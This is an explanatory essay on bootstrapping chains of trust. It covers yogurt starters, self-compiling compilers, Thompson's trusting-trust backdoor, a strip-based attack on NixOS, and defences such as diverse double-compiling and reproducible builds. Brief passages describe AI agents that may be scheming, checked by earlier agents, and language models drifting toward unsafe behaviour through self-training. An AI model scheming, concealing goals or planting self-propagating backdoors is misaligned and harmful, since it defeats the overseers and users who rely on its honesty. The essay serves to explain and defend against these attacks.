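# When bootstrapping arguments succeed and fail in engineering and mathematics

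## What is a bootstrapping argument?

A bootstrapping argument starts from something small that people already have reason to trust, uses it to justify something larger, and then uses the larger thing to justify whatever comes next. Engineers and mathematicians often use such arguments. For example, a programmer relies on a new compiler because an older compiler built it, and a laboratory relies on its scale because someone compared it with a more accurate one. Some AI researchers hope that each generation of AI systems can similarly help establish that the next one is safe.

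The name comes from the loops at the tops of tall boots. In the nineteenth century, pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps was a stock example of an impossible task. In 1834, an American newspaper joked that a Mr. Murphee might now lift himself over the Cumberland River that way. The technical term still describes a process that runs without outside help, but it no longer implies that the process is impossible. That implication was perhaps dropped too readily, since some bootstrapping arguments do establish nothing. The statistical "bootstrap", which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling a set of data, is a different idea.

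### Seed, step, check and guarantee

Making yogurt requires some existing yogurt. *Fermenting Yogurt at Home* (Nummer, 2002) describes heating milk, cooling it to a little above 110°F, stirring in a quarter cup of live yogurt and keeping the mixture warm for four to seven hours. Bacteria from the old yogurt multiply and produce lactic acid, which sets the milk once its pH falls to 4.6. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Making Yogurt at Home* advises saving a small portion as the starter for the next batch, so one tub from a shop can start a long series of batches.

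The *seed* is the first element of the chain, here the shop's tub. The cook trusts it on grounds other than the chain, such as the label and the dairy's reputation. The *step* is the operation that produces or certifies the next element, here adding the starter to milk and keeping it warm. A *check* is a test that the result of a step can fail. The cook looks at whether the milk has set, and Nummer advises throwing out batches that have not. The *guarantee* is the property that each step is supposed to preserve. For yogurt, it might be that every batch is safe to eat and able to start another.

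This check covers only part of the guarantee. Milk that sets has become acidic, but some dangerous bacteria tolerate acid. Nummer cites food poisoning outbreaks from one of them, *E. coli* O157:H7, as the reason heating is also necessary. But the heating comes before the starter goes in, so it doesn't kill microbes that arrive with the starter. A contaminated spoonful could produce a batch that sets well and then contaminates the next one. A bad taste or smell may reveal the problem, and the remedy is then a new culture, which means a new seed.

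Programmers have borrowed the yogurt example. Mes, from the GNU free-software project, is a small interpreter and compiler that help programmers build larger compilers from readable code. GNU's *Bootstrapping*, a chapter in the Mes manual, opens with the recipe "Add yogurt to milk." The milk stands for program text that anyone can read, and the yogurt stands for a ready-made program that the build needs but nobody can easily read.

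### Programs, proofs and AI systems

*Source code* is a program in the form people write and read. A *binary* is the form a machine runs, a long string of numbers that means little to people. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into a binary. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022), who work on removing unreadable binaries from the software build process, loosely define source code as documents designed for human understanding and acknowledge that the boundary is blurry.

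A compiler is itself a program, so something has to compile it. Many language designers write their compiler in the language it translates, which makes it *self-hosting*. They then need a working copy of the compiler before they can build it. They solve this by keeping an older compiled copy, which Courant and colleagues call a bootstrap binary, and using it to compile the new version.

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements in an exact symbolic language. Each statement either is an axiom, which the proof takes as given, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. Checking a line requires no understanding of the subject, so a machine can check them all. The proof shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

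*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of language models that learn from their own output, describes aligned systems as ones that match "our intended objectives". Nobody has a set of axioms and rules for determining whether a system does this. Checking alignment is much more like tasting the yogurt than checking a proof, because developers mostly test how a system behaves and judge what they see.

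### Bootstrapping a capability and bootstrapping trust

A chain can carry ability, or it can carry grounds for confidence, and people use the same word for both.

*Compiler Quest*, a tutorial on compiler writing, describes how to bootstrap an ability. It begins with a primitive compiler whose only merit is that it can build itself. The programmer uses it to write a slightly better compiler, then uses that one to add a few more features, and so on. The programmer can test each new compiler immediately by checking whether it accepts the new features.

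Trustworthiness is harder to check than capability. When one compiler builds another, the programmer also wants to know that the new compiler translates programs faithfully and adds nothing of its own. A compiler can gain features in every round while a hidden flaw in its binary persists unnoticed, because the tests for the new features aren't designed to detect it. Evidence that a bootstrapping chain has increased capability is therefore weak evidence that its result can be trusted.

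Specialists also disagree about what "to bootstrap" means. Courant and colleagues report that many compiler authors use it for building a compiler with an existing executable copy of itself. People who assemble operating systems often mean building a whole set of tools from starting materials that preferably include no such executable.

Bootstrapping plans for AI need to increase both the systems' capability and confidence in them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) models AI development as a sequence of increasingly capable agents. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, which roughly means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it helps assess Agent N+2. The model assumes that each new agent is more capable, but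 confidence that it is not scheming has to come from the research.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a part *trusted* if its failure can break the guarantee, and *trustworthy* if it does not in fact fail. Unlike in ordinary speech, calling a part trusted is not a compliment. The saved starter becomes trusted when the cook stirs it into the milk, whether or not it is clean. A clean jar of culture that never leaves the refrigerator is not trusted, because nothing depends on it.

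Shrinking the set of trusted parts is worth doing even when no single part gets better. Gaigalas (2026), in *Bootstrapping Is Not Security Paranoia*, argues for treating this as a matter of degree, because each reduction in the size or obscurity of what a build starts from shortens the list of assumptions a person has to accept. The list is never empty, since below the compiler are the operating system, the small programs built into the hardware, and the hardware itself, where, as Gaigalas observes, a person is trusting the physical world rather than software. Every chain has a seed that somebody accepts on grounds outside the chain. If the only support for the seed comes from later links in the same chain, the argument is circular, a problem that philosophers have analyzed at some length.

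Showing that a part is trustworthy requires knowing what it is supposed to do. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who held that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only to the extent that the requirements are well defined, sufficiently complete, and possible to evaluate accurately. Formal proofs meet this standard very well, at least for following the rules, and yogurt meets it passably. Alignment meets it poorly, because "our intended objectives" is not yet a specification that anyone could hold a system to.

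### Staying the same, decaying and growing

A guarantee can pass along a chain unchanged. In a formal proof, for example, if the axioms are true and every rule yields only true statements from true statements, then the millionth line is as true as the first. Mathematicians call this reasoning induction. The seed has the property and the step always preserves it, so every element has it. Security researchers have used the same pattern to argue that a computer system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and moves only in ways that preserve security. The conclusion does not follow if a step preserves the property nearly always rather than always.

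Yogurt cultures can hold steady, decay or improve. According to the NHPR radio report *Eternal Yogurt* (2012), the few isolated strains in typical store-bought yogurt last perhaps a generation or two of home batches. Heirloom cultures, which are diverse communities of bacteria, can last indefinitely if someone makes a new batch about every seven days. One expert fermenter lost a culture by forgetting to do this.

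In *A Study on the Stability and Carbohydrate Metabolic Traits of Starter Cultures*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) grew eight strains of the two standard yogurt bacteria for 2,000 generations and found that both species fermented more actively at the end than at the start. One strain began growing after 4.4 hours instead of 5.0, and its maximum growth rate rose from 0.634 to 0.887. These were single strains grown under steady laboratory conditions, so the result does not show that yogurt made repeatedly at home from a shop's tub would also improve. Growth improved because repeated transfer to fresh food favors bacteria that multiply fast, but such transfer does not in itself favor flavor or safety.

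There is already evidence of decay in AI models. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* starts with a language model that responds safely to harmful requests, then repeatedly trains it on its own responses, elicited with a harmless cue. Unsafe behavior can gradually increase even though nobody is trying to corrupt the model. In tests on models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the effect was worse in the larger ones. This trend is a concern for any scheme in which each model is supposed to be more capable than the last.

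### The arithmetic of decay

The simplest model of decay dates from 1699. *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an anonymous essay that scholars now attribute to the English churchman George Hooper, considers a report that passes from one person to the next. Suppose a messenger who deserves five-sixths of full confidence brings word of a gift of £1,200. The news is then worth £1,000. If the messenger heard it from someone equally reliable, the listener's confidence should be five-sixths of five-sixths, or about 0.69. With a third such person in the chain, it should be about 0.58.

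If each step independently preserves a property with probability *p*, the property survives *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.99, the probability of survival is about 0.61 after 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100.

| Chance that one step preserves the property | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Steps until the odds are about even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 7 |
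| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 6,931 |

Hooper reached nearly the same figure as the second row by treating lost confidence like compound interest. If each reporter preserves 100/101 of the certainty, it falls to half by the seventieth reporter. Having 99 percent confidence after 100 steps requires each step to be about 99.99 percent reliable, and testing a step to that standard takes many thousands of trials.

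The arithmetic is similar for repeated use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures in a system used millions of times. At one failure per million uses, the chance of a million uses without a failure is again about 0.37. Unlike a failure in a chain, which passes to everything built afterward, a failure in one use may affect only that use.

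In the model, steps fail independently, nothing repairs a failure, and nobody is trying to cause one. None of these assumptions holds for real chains, but that does not always make the chains more likely to fail.

The steps may not be independent. If a single cause decides every step, such as one thermometer that the cook uses for every batch, the steps succeed or fail together. A chain of 100 steps, each with a 0.99 chance of success, then survives with probability 0.99 instead of 0.37. The same dependence removes the value of extra witnesses. Hooper calculated that two people who each deserve five-sixths of full confidence together give 35/36 when they attest to the same thing. If the second person is only repeating the first, the listener's confidence should be five-sixths at best. Damage can also accumulate, as it seems to in the self-trained language models, where each round's output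 is the training material for the next and no fixed probability per step describes the whole run.

Repair makes a property much more likely to survive a long chain. Nummer's remedy for a poor starter is to buy fresh culture for every batch, which cuts the chain to a single step. Another remedy is to check each batch and redo the ones that fail. If each step still fails one time in a hundred, but the check catches nine in ten failures, the property survives 100 steps with a probability of about 0.90. Some constructions even make the guarantee stronger as the chain gets longer.

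The probabilities are misleading when an adversary is involved. A figure of 0.99 accounts for accidental failures, but someone who wants the chain to fail will look for the one case in a hundred and cause it deliberately. The attacker may need to succeed only once. Courant and colleagues describe how malicious logic in a bootstrap binary could reinsert itself each time the compiler is rebuilt from clean source code, so that later steps reliably preserve the flaw.

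## How does a compiler build itself, and what can survive the rebuild?

For a compiler, the guarantee is that each binary *corresponds* to its source code. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a dissertation on corrupted compilers, defines this to mean that the binary always behaves as the source specifies when it runs on a machine that works correctly. When the two correspond, a person can find out what a program will do by reading its source. Correspondence is difficult to establish for a self-hosting compiler, because an older binary of the same compiler usually compiles its source.

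### Making the first compiler

A new language's first compiler needs help from outside the language, because nothing can translate that language yet. The simplest solution is to write the compiler in another language that already works on the machine, often assembly language, whose statements correspond closely to the machine's own instructions.

Another solution uses an interpreter, a program that runs source code directly without translating it into a binary. In the early 1960s, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote a Lisp compiler entirely in Lisp. They ran it in the existing Lisp interpreter with its own source as input, and it produced a compiled version of itself. *The First Lisp Compiler*, a web page about their code, quotes them as saying that no compiler had compiled itself this way before.

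A person can also do the translating by hand. *Compiling a Piece of Paper*, a programming teacher's retelling of an interview with the Unix pioneer Ken Thompson, describes how Thompson's colleague Doug McIlroy did this for TMG, a language for writing compilers. McIlroy wrote a TMG compiler in TMG on paper, then worked through its steps himself, using the compiler's own text as the input. In a mailing-list message, *bringing up the fist [sic] C compiler*, Ritchie (2002) instead says that McIlroy first wrote TMG in assembly language and then bootstrapped it into itself.

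C came out of a longer chain, which its designer, Dennis Ritchie, describes in *The Development of the C Language* (1993). Thompson began with a small computer, the PDP-7, that had no software useful to him. He wrote the first Unix programs on a larger machine, which produced paper tapes that he carried to the PDP-7. Once the PDP-7 had its own editor and assembler, he no longer needed the tapes. McIlroy then added TMG, which Thompson used to make a compiler for a new language, B. Thompson then rewrote the B compiler in B. In 1971 Ritchie began extending B and rewriting its compiler, and the result became C.

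Self-hosting helped Thompson keep the B compiler small enough to fit in memory. Each feature he added to B made the compiler larger, until it barely fit. He could then rewrite the compiler to use the new feature, which made it smaller again.

By the end of such a process, the programmers have a compiler written in its own language and a binary that can compile that source code. They can then throw away the paper tapes and the assembly-language version. The current source contains no record of them, although every later binary descends from them.

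### The three-stage build

GCC, the GNU project's widely used set of compilers, builds itself three times by default when installed from source. *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's manual, describes the sequence. The compiler already on the machine translates GCC's source into a new compiler, stage 1. Stage 1 translates the same source into stage 2, and stage 2 translates it again into stage 3. The build then compares stage 2 with stage 3.

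Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output from the same input. Their outputs are stages 2 and 3, which should therefore match exactly. Comparing stage 1 with stage 2 would be no use, because different compilers translated them, and the old compiler may, for instance, produce slower code than the new one.

According to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch in this check normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, and users should investigate and report it as a potentially serious bug. Rebuilding also removes some faults. If the old compiler only made stage 1 slow, stage 2 will not be slow, because stage 1 follows the new source when it generates code. An accidental fault in the old compiler survives only if it makes each new compiler recreate it.

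The comparison is easier to interpret in symbols. Let *C(s, b)* be the binary that results from running compiler *b* on source *s*. Then:

- stage 1 = *C(s, old compiler)*
- stage 2 = *C(s, stage 1)*
- stage 3 = *C(s, stage 2)*

If stages 2 and 3 are identical, then *C(s, stage 2)* = stage 2. This makes stage 2 a *fixed point*, because rebuilding it from this source gives the same binary. Every later build would also match, so further rounds provide no new evidence. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC*, a guide for people who write operating systems, accurately describes the result as a stable toolchain. GCC's manual goes further and says the comparison "ensures that the compiler is running properly".

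Matching outputs do not prove that a compiler is correct, because many incorrect compilers are also fixed points. Wheeler reports a theorem by Wolfgang Goerigk, who traces the test to a 1986 book by the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth. Under the theorem, the outputs will match if the starting compiler, the source and the first new compiler are correct, the last two are deterministic, every compilation finishes, and the hardware works. The theorem does not establish that matching outputs imply any of those conditions.

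Comparing the stages can miss a fault, partly because the comparison exercises only the features the compiler itself uses. Suppose a compiler mistranslates division by negative numbers, but its own source never divides by a negative number. Every stage will then have the fault, and every comparison will succeed. The source may also contain a mistake that all the stages reproduce. And, as Wheeler emphasizes, a malicious starting compiler can produce a malicious stage 2 and an identical stage 3.

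### Thompson's three stages

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, made the malicious case famous. It builds up the idea in three stages.

In college, Thompson and his friends enjoyed the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes the usual solution. The programmer stores the program's text once, as data, with a placeholder where the data itself belongs. The program prints the stored text and, on reaching the placeholder, prints the same data again. The placeholder is needed because a text that contained a full copy of itself would never end. Thompson needed two facts about such programs: another program can easily write one, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with everything else.

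The second stage shows that a compiler's binary can contain information that is missing from its source. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler's source in effect defines `\n` as `\n`, without giving the character's number. This works because the existing binary already replaces `\n` with the right number when it compiles that source.

Thompson then supposes that someone wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejects source that uses `\v`, since nothing has defined it. So the programmer writes the character's number, 11, in the source, compiles it and installs the result. The new binary accepts `\v`, and the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, but each binary compiles it into the next. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program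 as he had seen. The change is harmless, and most programmers would consider the final source an improvement.

In the third stage the programmer uses the same method to pass on a flaw. Thompson made two additions to the C compiler. One recognized the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and made the compiled version accept a secret password as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have found this addition quickly. The other recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the compiled version, using the trick from the first stage. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the binary and deleted the additions from the source. Whenever someone rebuilt the compiler from the clean source, the installed binary would insert them again.

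This is the trusting-trust attack. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have targeted any program that handles other programs, or even hardware microcode, and that such flaws become harder to detect at lower levels.

Thompson said that he had first read of the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system, but he could not identify the document and asked readers for the reference. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), had written it under the title *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*. They observed that the Multics compiler for the PL/I language was itself written in PL/I, so a "trap door" in its binary could maintain itself even when someone recompiled the compiler. They added that a trap door would work equally well in an assembler. The compiler trap door would require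 detailed knowledge of the compiler, but they judged it quite practical, and thought that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times their estimated costs nominal.

Thompson had working code, but almost nobody saw it for decades. At a conference in March 2023, he said he had been waiting since the lecture for someone to ask for it. Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked that September and published the code the next month. Cox dates it to between June 1974 and June 1975, soon after the Air Force report. It has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script, and Cox was surprised by how short and simple it was.

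Cox also ran it on an emulator of a 1970s Unix system, and the results show that the fixed-point comparison proves little. A clean compiler built from the original source took up 10,724 bytes. Given the same clean source, the corrupted compiler produced a 12,918-byte binary. At first this differed slightly from the compiler that made it, because the binary included the name of the source file. After one more round, the corrupted compiler reproduced itself exactly, so it would have passed a comparison like GCC's.

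### Did anyone at Bell Labs notice?

A Bell Labs group called PWB (Programmer's Workbench) took a copy of Thompson's compiler, and its `login` program later acquired the flaw too. Accounts differ on what the group noticed.

Wheeler writes in his dissertation that Thompson subverted another Bell Labs group and that the attack "was never detected". This may reflect Thompson's own view, since Wheeler thanks him for comments on the work. According to Cox, Thompson said at the 2023 conference that he had released the compiler in a controlled way and tracked whether the group found the flaw, and that they didn't. He added that they broke it because of a technical effect, without finding out what it was.

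McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a thread on a Unix history mailing list, remembered it differently. He was impressed that the PWB group had found the flaw "even though they weren't looking for it." Thompson (2021) replied that the group had seen the compiler grow by one byte when they recompiled it, and by another when they repeated this, because of a bug he had made. They experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part, and he was not sure that they ever realized what was happening.

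Linderman (2021) recalled in the same discussion that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names inside the compiler's binary, perhaps because of the extra byte, and found a reference to a subroutine that was not in the source. Cox drew on several other accounts and concluded that the group noticed something was wrong because the compiler kept growing, and that they ended up with a clean compiler.

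These are memories of events more than 45 years earlier, and some details are probably wrong. Cox points out, for example, that Unix binaries of the time had to contain an even number of bytes, so the compiler would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. But the later accounts are reasonably consistent. The group saw a symptom and removed its cause, but it is unclear whether they realized that someone had put it there deliberately. "Never detected" is defensible only if detection means recognizing that it was deliberate.

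The discovery also depended on luck. Because of the bug, the corrupted compiler was not a fixed point, and comparing a few successive builds was enough to show that something was wrong. The version that Cox ran does not grow, because Thompson had corrected the bug, which is the only mistake known to have revealed the corruption.

### The same flaw in an ordinary build tool

A compiler's job is to write other programs, but a much simpler tool can carry the same kind of flaw. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* with `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information, such as debugging labels, from compiled programs. `strip` never reads or produces source code.

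They worked with NixOS, a Linux distribution, or complete operating system that volunteers or companies assemble from thousands of separate packages. The NixOS build starts with a seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler and a copy of `strip`, and uses them to rebuild the same tools from source in several rounds. By default, the build runs `strip` on the finished programs in every package, including each new copy of `strip`.

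Malka and colleagues identify three conditions that together let a flaw in a build tool propagate itself:

1. The build trusts the tool before building it from source. `strip` meets this condition because it comes with the seed.
2. An old copy of the tool modifies the new copy. The old `strip` processes the newly compiled one.
3. The new copy later does the same job. The next round of the build uses the new `strip`.

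Thompson's compiler and a yogurt starter both meet all three conditions, but many tools do not. Malka and colleagues examined nearly forty utilities that the NixOS build uses directly. Programs that unpack archives or edit source text were trusted from the start, but they fail the second condition because they do not normally rewrite finished programs. `strip` and one other utility clearly met all three conditions, and two file-copying tools plausibly did.

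The researchers altered only the seed's copy of the `strip` program and left all source code and build instructions unchanged. The alteration spread to each later copy of `strip` and to the other programs that `strip` processed. Every affected program printed a short message when someone ran it normally, a harmless stand-in for malicious behavior.

They then built the NixOS graphical installer, which contains 1,199 package outputs and 3,799 programs that a user can start. The researchers could check the 3,791 programs that run from a command line, and 3,790 of them printed the message. The exception was the web browser Firefox, whose build instructions disable `strip`. The affected programs were written in several languages, since `strip` works on finished programs regardless of their source language.

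No package failed to build. The researchers also ran the distribution's functional tests, and none failed. These tests start a complete virtual computer and imitate ordinary work, such as using graphical applications or installing the system from scratch.

NixOS rebuilds its tools several times, partly so that the final set no longer refers to the seed, the original ready-made programs, when it runs. The build achieved this, but the final `strip` was still corrupt. Someone who checked only the finished system's dependencies would have found no connection to the altered program.

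In one respect this flaw is harder to remove than Thompson's. A corrupted compiler has to recognize its own source, so a large enough rewrite of that source may stop the flaw from spreading. Rewriting the source of `strip` would not stop this flaw, because the corrupted copy works only on the finished program.

The researchers assumed an attacker who could replace a program in the seed, and getting that access would probably be the hard part. They tested one revision of one distribution on one type of processor, and other distributions may not use `strip` in the same way. They also deliberately made their version easy to spot. They did show that once the alteration is in the seed, normal rebuilding from clean source spreads it instead of removing it.

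### Honest source, passing tests, dishonest binary

In both cases the source was clean, so a careful reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong. Reviewing the source shows what the binary should do. To conclude that the binary does this, the reviewer also has to trust every tool that helped produce or modify the binary.

Tests examine the binary itself, but they seldom reveal a hidden addition. Thompson's `login` accepted every correct password, so it would have passed any ordinary test. A tester could have exposed the addition only by trying the one secret password. In the code that Cox published, that password is seven lowercase letters, which allows about eight billion possibilities, so a few thousand correctly handled logins would be little evidence that no secret password exists.

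The remaining option is to examine the binary directly. Linderman's story suggests that this can work on a small program with conveniently named parts. Wheeler considers it impractical for modern compilers, which are large, complicated and constantly changing. Software can help compare a binary with its source, but compilers rearrange code to make it faster, so even an untampered binary may look very different from its source. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary binaries always behave alike.

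Wheeler also describes some remedies that only move the problem. Users could insist on source code and compile everything themselves, but their own compiler may already be corrupt. They could use interpreted languages, but somebody has to supply a binary of the interpreter.

Go's developers chose a rule that at least makes clear what must be trusted. As Cox explains, they never require the Go compiler to rebuild itself. Each version builds from an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C. Anyone can repeat the chain from there, so a flaw that exists only in someone's Go binary will not reappear in the result. The chain still depends on the C compiler that builds Go 1.4, and C compilers are usually self-hosting.

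## How can a corrupted compiler be caught?

Thompson's flaw survives because each compiler binary is built only by the one before it. There are three main defences. Diverse double-compiling checks the compiler using an unrelated one. Reproducible builds let independent parties repeat a build step and compare the results. A full-source bootstrap starts again from a seed small enough for a person to read in full.

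### Diverse double-compiling

The programmer Henry Spencer sketched double-compiling in an online post in 1998. Wheeler named it, gave the first public demonstration in 2005, and later provided a formal proof.

Suppose a tester has a compiler binary, *A*, and the source code that supposedly produced it, *sₐ*. The tester also needs a second compiler, *T*, and the source of *A*'s *parent*, the compiler that supposedly compiled *A*. The parent's source, *sₚ*, is often *sₐ* itself or an older version of it, and *T* must be able to compile it. As before, *C(s, b)* means source *s* compiled by *b*.

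1. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler, which gives *X* = *C(sₚ, T)*.
2. Compile the suspect's source with that result, which gives *Y* = *C(sₐ, X)*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

If they match, *A* corresponds to its source, provided that some assumptions hold.

The method doesn't compare the output of *T* with anything, so it doesn't need two different compilers to produce the same output. People often object that they never do, and Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, complains that this misunderstanding is especially hard to correct. *X* will look nothing like the original parent binary, but both are translations of *sₚ*, so they should behave alike. For example, if two C compilers translate a program that prints 2+2, the binaries will differ but both will print 4. Here the program is itself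 a compiler, and its output is the binary in step 2.

For Thompson's compiler, *T* would not contain the two hidden additions, so *X* would be a clean translation of the clean source. *Y* should then be the clean binary, which would not match the corrupted one.

### What the proof assumes

The main proof assumes that *T* translates *sₚ* accurately and that *sₚ* describes a compiler that translates *sₐ* accurately. Then *X* translates *sₐ* accurately, so *Y* corresponds to *sₐ*. If *A* is identical to *Y*, then *A* corresponds to *sₐ* too. The tester must also be able to trust the program that makes the comparison, the machines that run the test, and the way they obtained their copy of *A*. The proof doesn't depend on the parent's binary or on how *A* was actually made, so an attacker gains nothing by controlling both.

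This would be of little use if clean compilers usually failed the test, so Wheeler also proved that under normal conditions they pass. *A* and *Y* will be identical if three further things are true:

- *A* really did come from compiling *sₐ* with the parent.
- The parent's binary corresponds to *sₚ*.
- The compiler that *sₚ* describes is deterministic and portable, meaning that it gives the same output for this input every time and on every machine involved.

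A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. It doesn't prove tampering, because a good compiler with a few unused bytes appended would also fail the comparison.

An automated theorem prover found these proofs and a separate program checked every line, so the reasoning is very secure. But the assumption about *T* usually goes unproved, so Wheeler describes passing the test as more like a legal proof than a mathematical one. Testers can strengthen the evidence by repeating the test with other compilers.

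### Three demonstrations

In the 2005 demonstration, Wheeler used tcc, a small C compiler, as the suspect and GCC as the second compiler. At first the binaries did not match, although he had good reason to think that tcc was clean. After much searching, he found two innocent causes. One was a known bug in how tcc converted certain small numbers, which made a self-compiled tcc choose longer forms of some instructions than a GCC-compiled one did. The other was that tcc stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space without clearing the last two bytes. After he patched both, the binaries were identical.

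The test had so far only passed clean compilers, which is weak evidence that it can catch a corrupted one. The next demonstration therefore used two Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one deliberately corrupted. Both could regenerate themselves from the clean source, so both would have passed a fixed-point comparison like GCC's. They also gave the same output for a program that calculates factorials, and differed only when they compiled a program called `login`. Double-compiling reproduced the correct compiler exactly and did not reproduce the corrupted one. A listing of the differences showed code that checked for the login program, which a clean compiler would not need.

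Checking GCC was much harder. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built that copy. Wheeler instead built a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect and used Intel's C compiler as the second compiler. The results differed again. GCC's build procedure was supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but it copied one library from the first stage into the second, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. After he corrected the procedure, the results matched exactly.

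This shows that the method works on a large industrial compiler. Because he tested his own copy of GCC, the result does not show that any copy people had installed at the time was clean.

### Why the second compiler can be a bad one

*T* only has to translate one program correctly. It can be slow, lack most features, be full of bugs, and even be malicious, as long as the bugs and malice don't affect that compilation. If a bug does affect the result, it will probably cause a mismatch, which wastes the tester's time but gives no false assurance.

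A corrupted *A* passes only if the test process shares its failure, introducing exactly the additions that *A* contains. An attacker could try to arrange this by corrupting *T* as well. But the defender chooses *T*, possibly long after the attack, and may use several compilers or write a private one. The attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick, all with the same effect. Attackers usually need to find only one weak point, but Wheeler observes that the defender has the advantage here.

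Double-compiling resembles an older technique in which engineers run several independently written versions of a program and use the majority output. Experiments found that such versions tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes the majority less reliable. Wheeler argues that this matters little for double-compiling. The older technique needs versions that are right on every input, whereas double-compiling has only one relevant input, the two pieces of source code. Double-compiling is also meant to detect a deliberate addition that copies itself, which two unrelated teams are very unlikely to write identically by accident. A single mismatch is enough to start an investigation, so no majority is needed. The test can still miss an ordinary bug that both compilers share, but it was not meant to prove them correct.

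A match also does not show that the source is harmless, only that reading it is worthwhile. An attacker could put malicious code into one version's source and remove it from the next, leaving a corrupted binary that rebuilds itself from clean source. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends testing every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

### Reproducible builds

Most people install binaries that someone else compiled, so an attacker who breaks into a distribution's build servers can alter the binaries without changing the source. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) defines a build as *reproducible* if anyone with the same source, instructions and build environment can recreate the binary bit for bit. Other people can then rebuild the program and detect the alteration when their binary doesn't match the distributed one.

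Making builds reproducible mostly takes tedious repair. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) examines 422 documented kinds of failure and attributes 30 percent to embedded dates and times, 17 percent to randomness and 16 percent to embedded file locations. It also recounts how the company Cygnus made the main GNU programming tools reproducible in the 1990s, and how later changes broke some of this and people had to fix it again. Interest revived in 2011, when Bitcoin's developers made their software reproducible to assure users that nobody had modified it to steal their money. The Tor Browser followed two years later, and then volunteers at Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, took up the work.

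Levsen, who has worked on this at Debian since 2014, reported the current rates in May 2026. Drexel and colleagues give a figure for Arch Linux from late 2023. *Nix* (2026), a study of the package system behind NixOS, cites an analysis of more than 700,000 package builds.

| Packages | Date | Share that rebuild identically | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian "forky" (next release), ordinary PC processors | May 2026 | 97.2% | Levsen |
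| Debian "forky", RISC-V processors | May 2026 | 91.6% | Levsen |
| Debian "trixie" (stable release), ordinary PC processors | May 2026 | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Arch Linux | November 2023 | 75.8% | Drexel and colleagues |
| NixOS package collection | Versions from 2017 to 2023 | 69% to 91%, rising | *Nix* |

These rates are not strictly comparable. The Debian figures come from a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes, while older Debian figures come from building each package twice under deliberately varied conditions. The distributions are also unusually good at reproducible builds. Reproducible Builds (2026), the monthly report of the project that coordinates the work, summarizes a study of 2,000 software repositories with recipes for Docker, a tool for packaging programs. Only 56 percent of the recipes worked, and 2.7 percent of those gave identical results by default. Better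 settings raised that share to about 21 percent.

Debian has now made reproducibility close to compulsory. In May 2026 its release team began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages", but acknowledged in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can also stay for now. The last few percent of packages matter more than their number suggests, because a mismatch in a package that never matches is not evidence of an attack.

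People also have to carry out the check. Drexel and colleagues note that there are few independent rebuilders and that the Reproducible Builds project runs most of them. Drexel's team set up its own rebuilder for Arch Linux on a refurbished PC and found a packaging mistake in 16 packages related to Certbot, a widely used program for installing website security certificates. Levsen urged listeners to run more rebuilders, asking "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" *Lila* (2026) describes a system that lets many NixOS users pool their build results in one database.

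### The same tool on both sides

Independent rebuilders do not help if they all use the same corrupted compiler. The publisher of a program distributes *C(s, b)*, the binary that compiler *b* produces from source *s*. A verifier who follows the instructions also runs *b* on *s* and gets the same binary. If *b* inserts a back door, both binaries contain it and they still match. A comparison can only reveal the effect of something that differs between the two builds.

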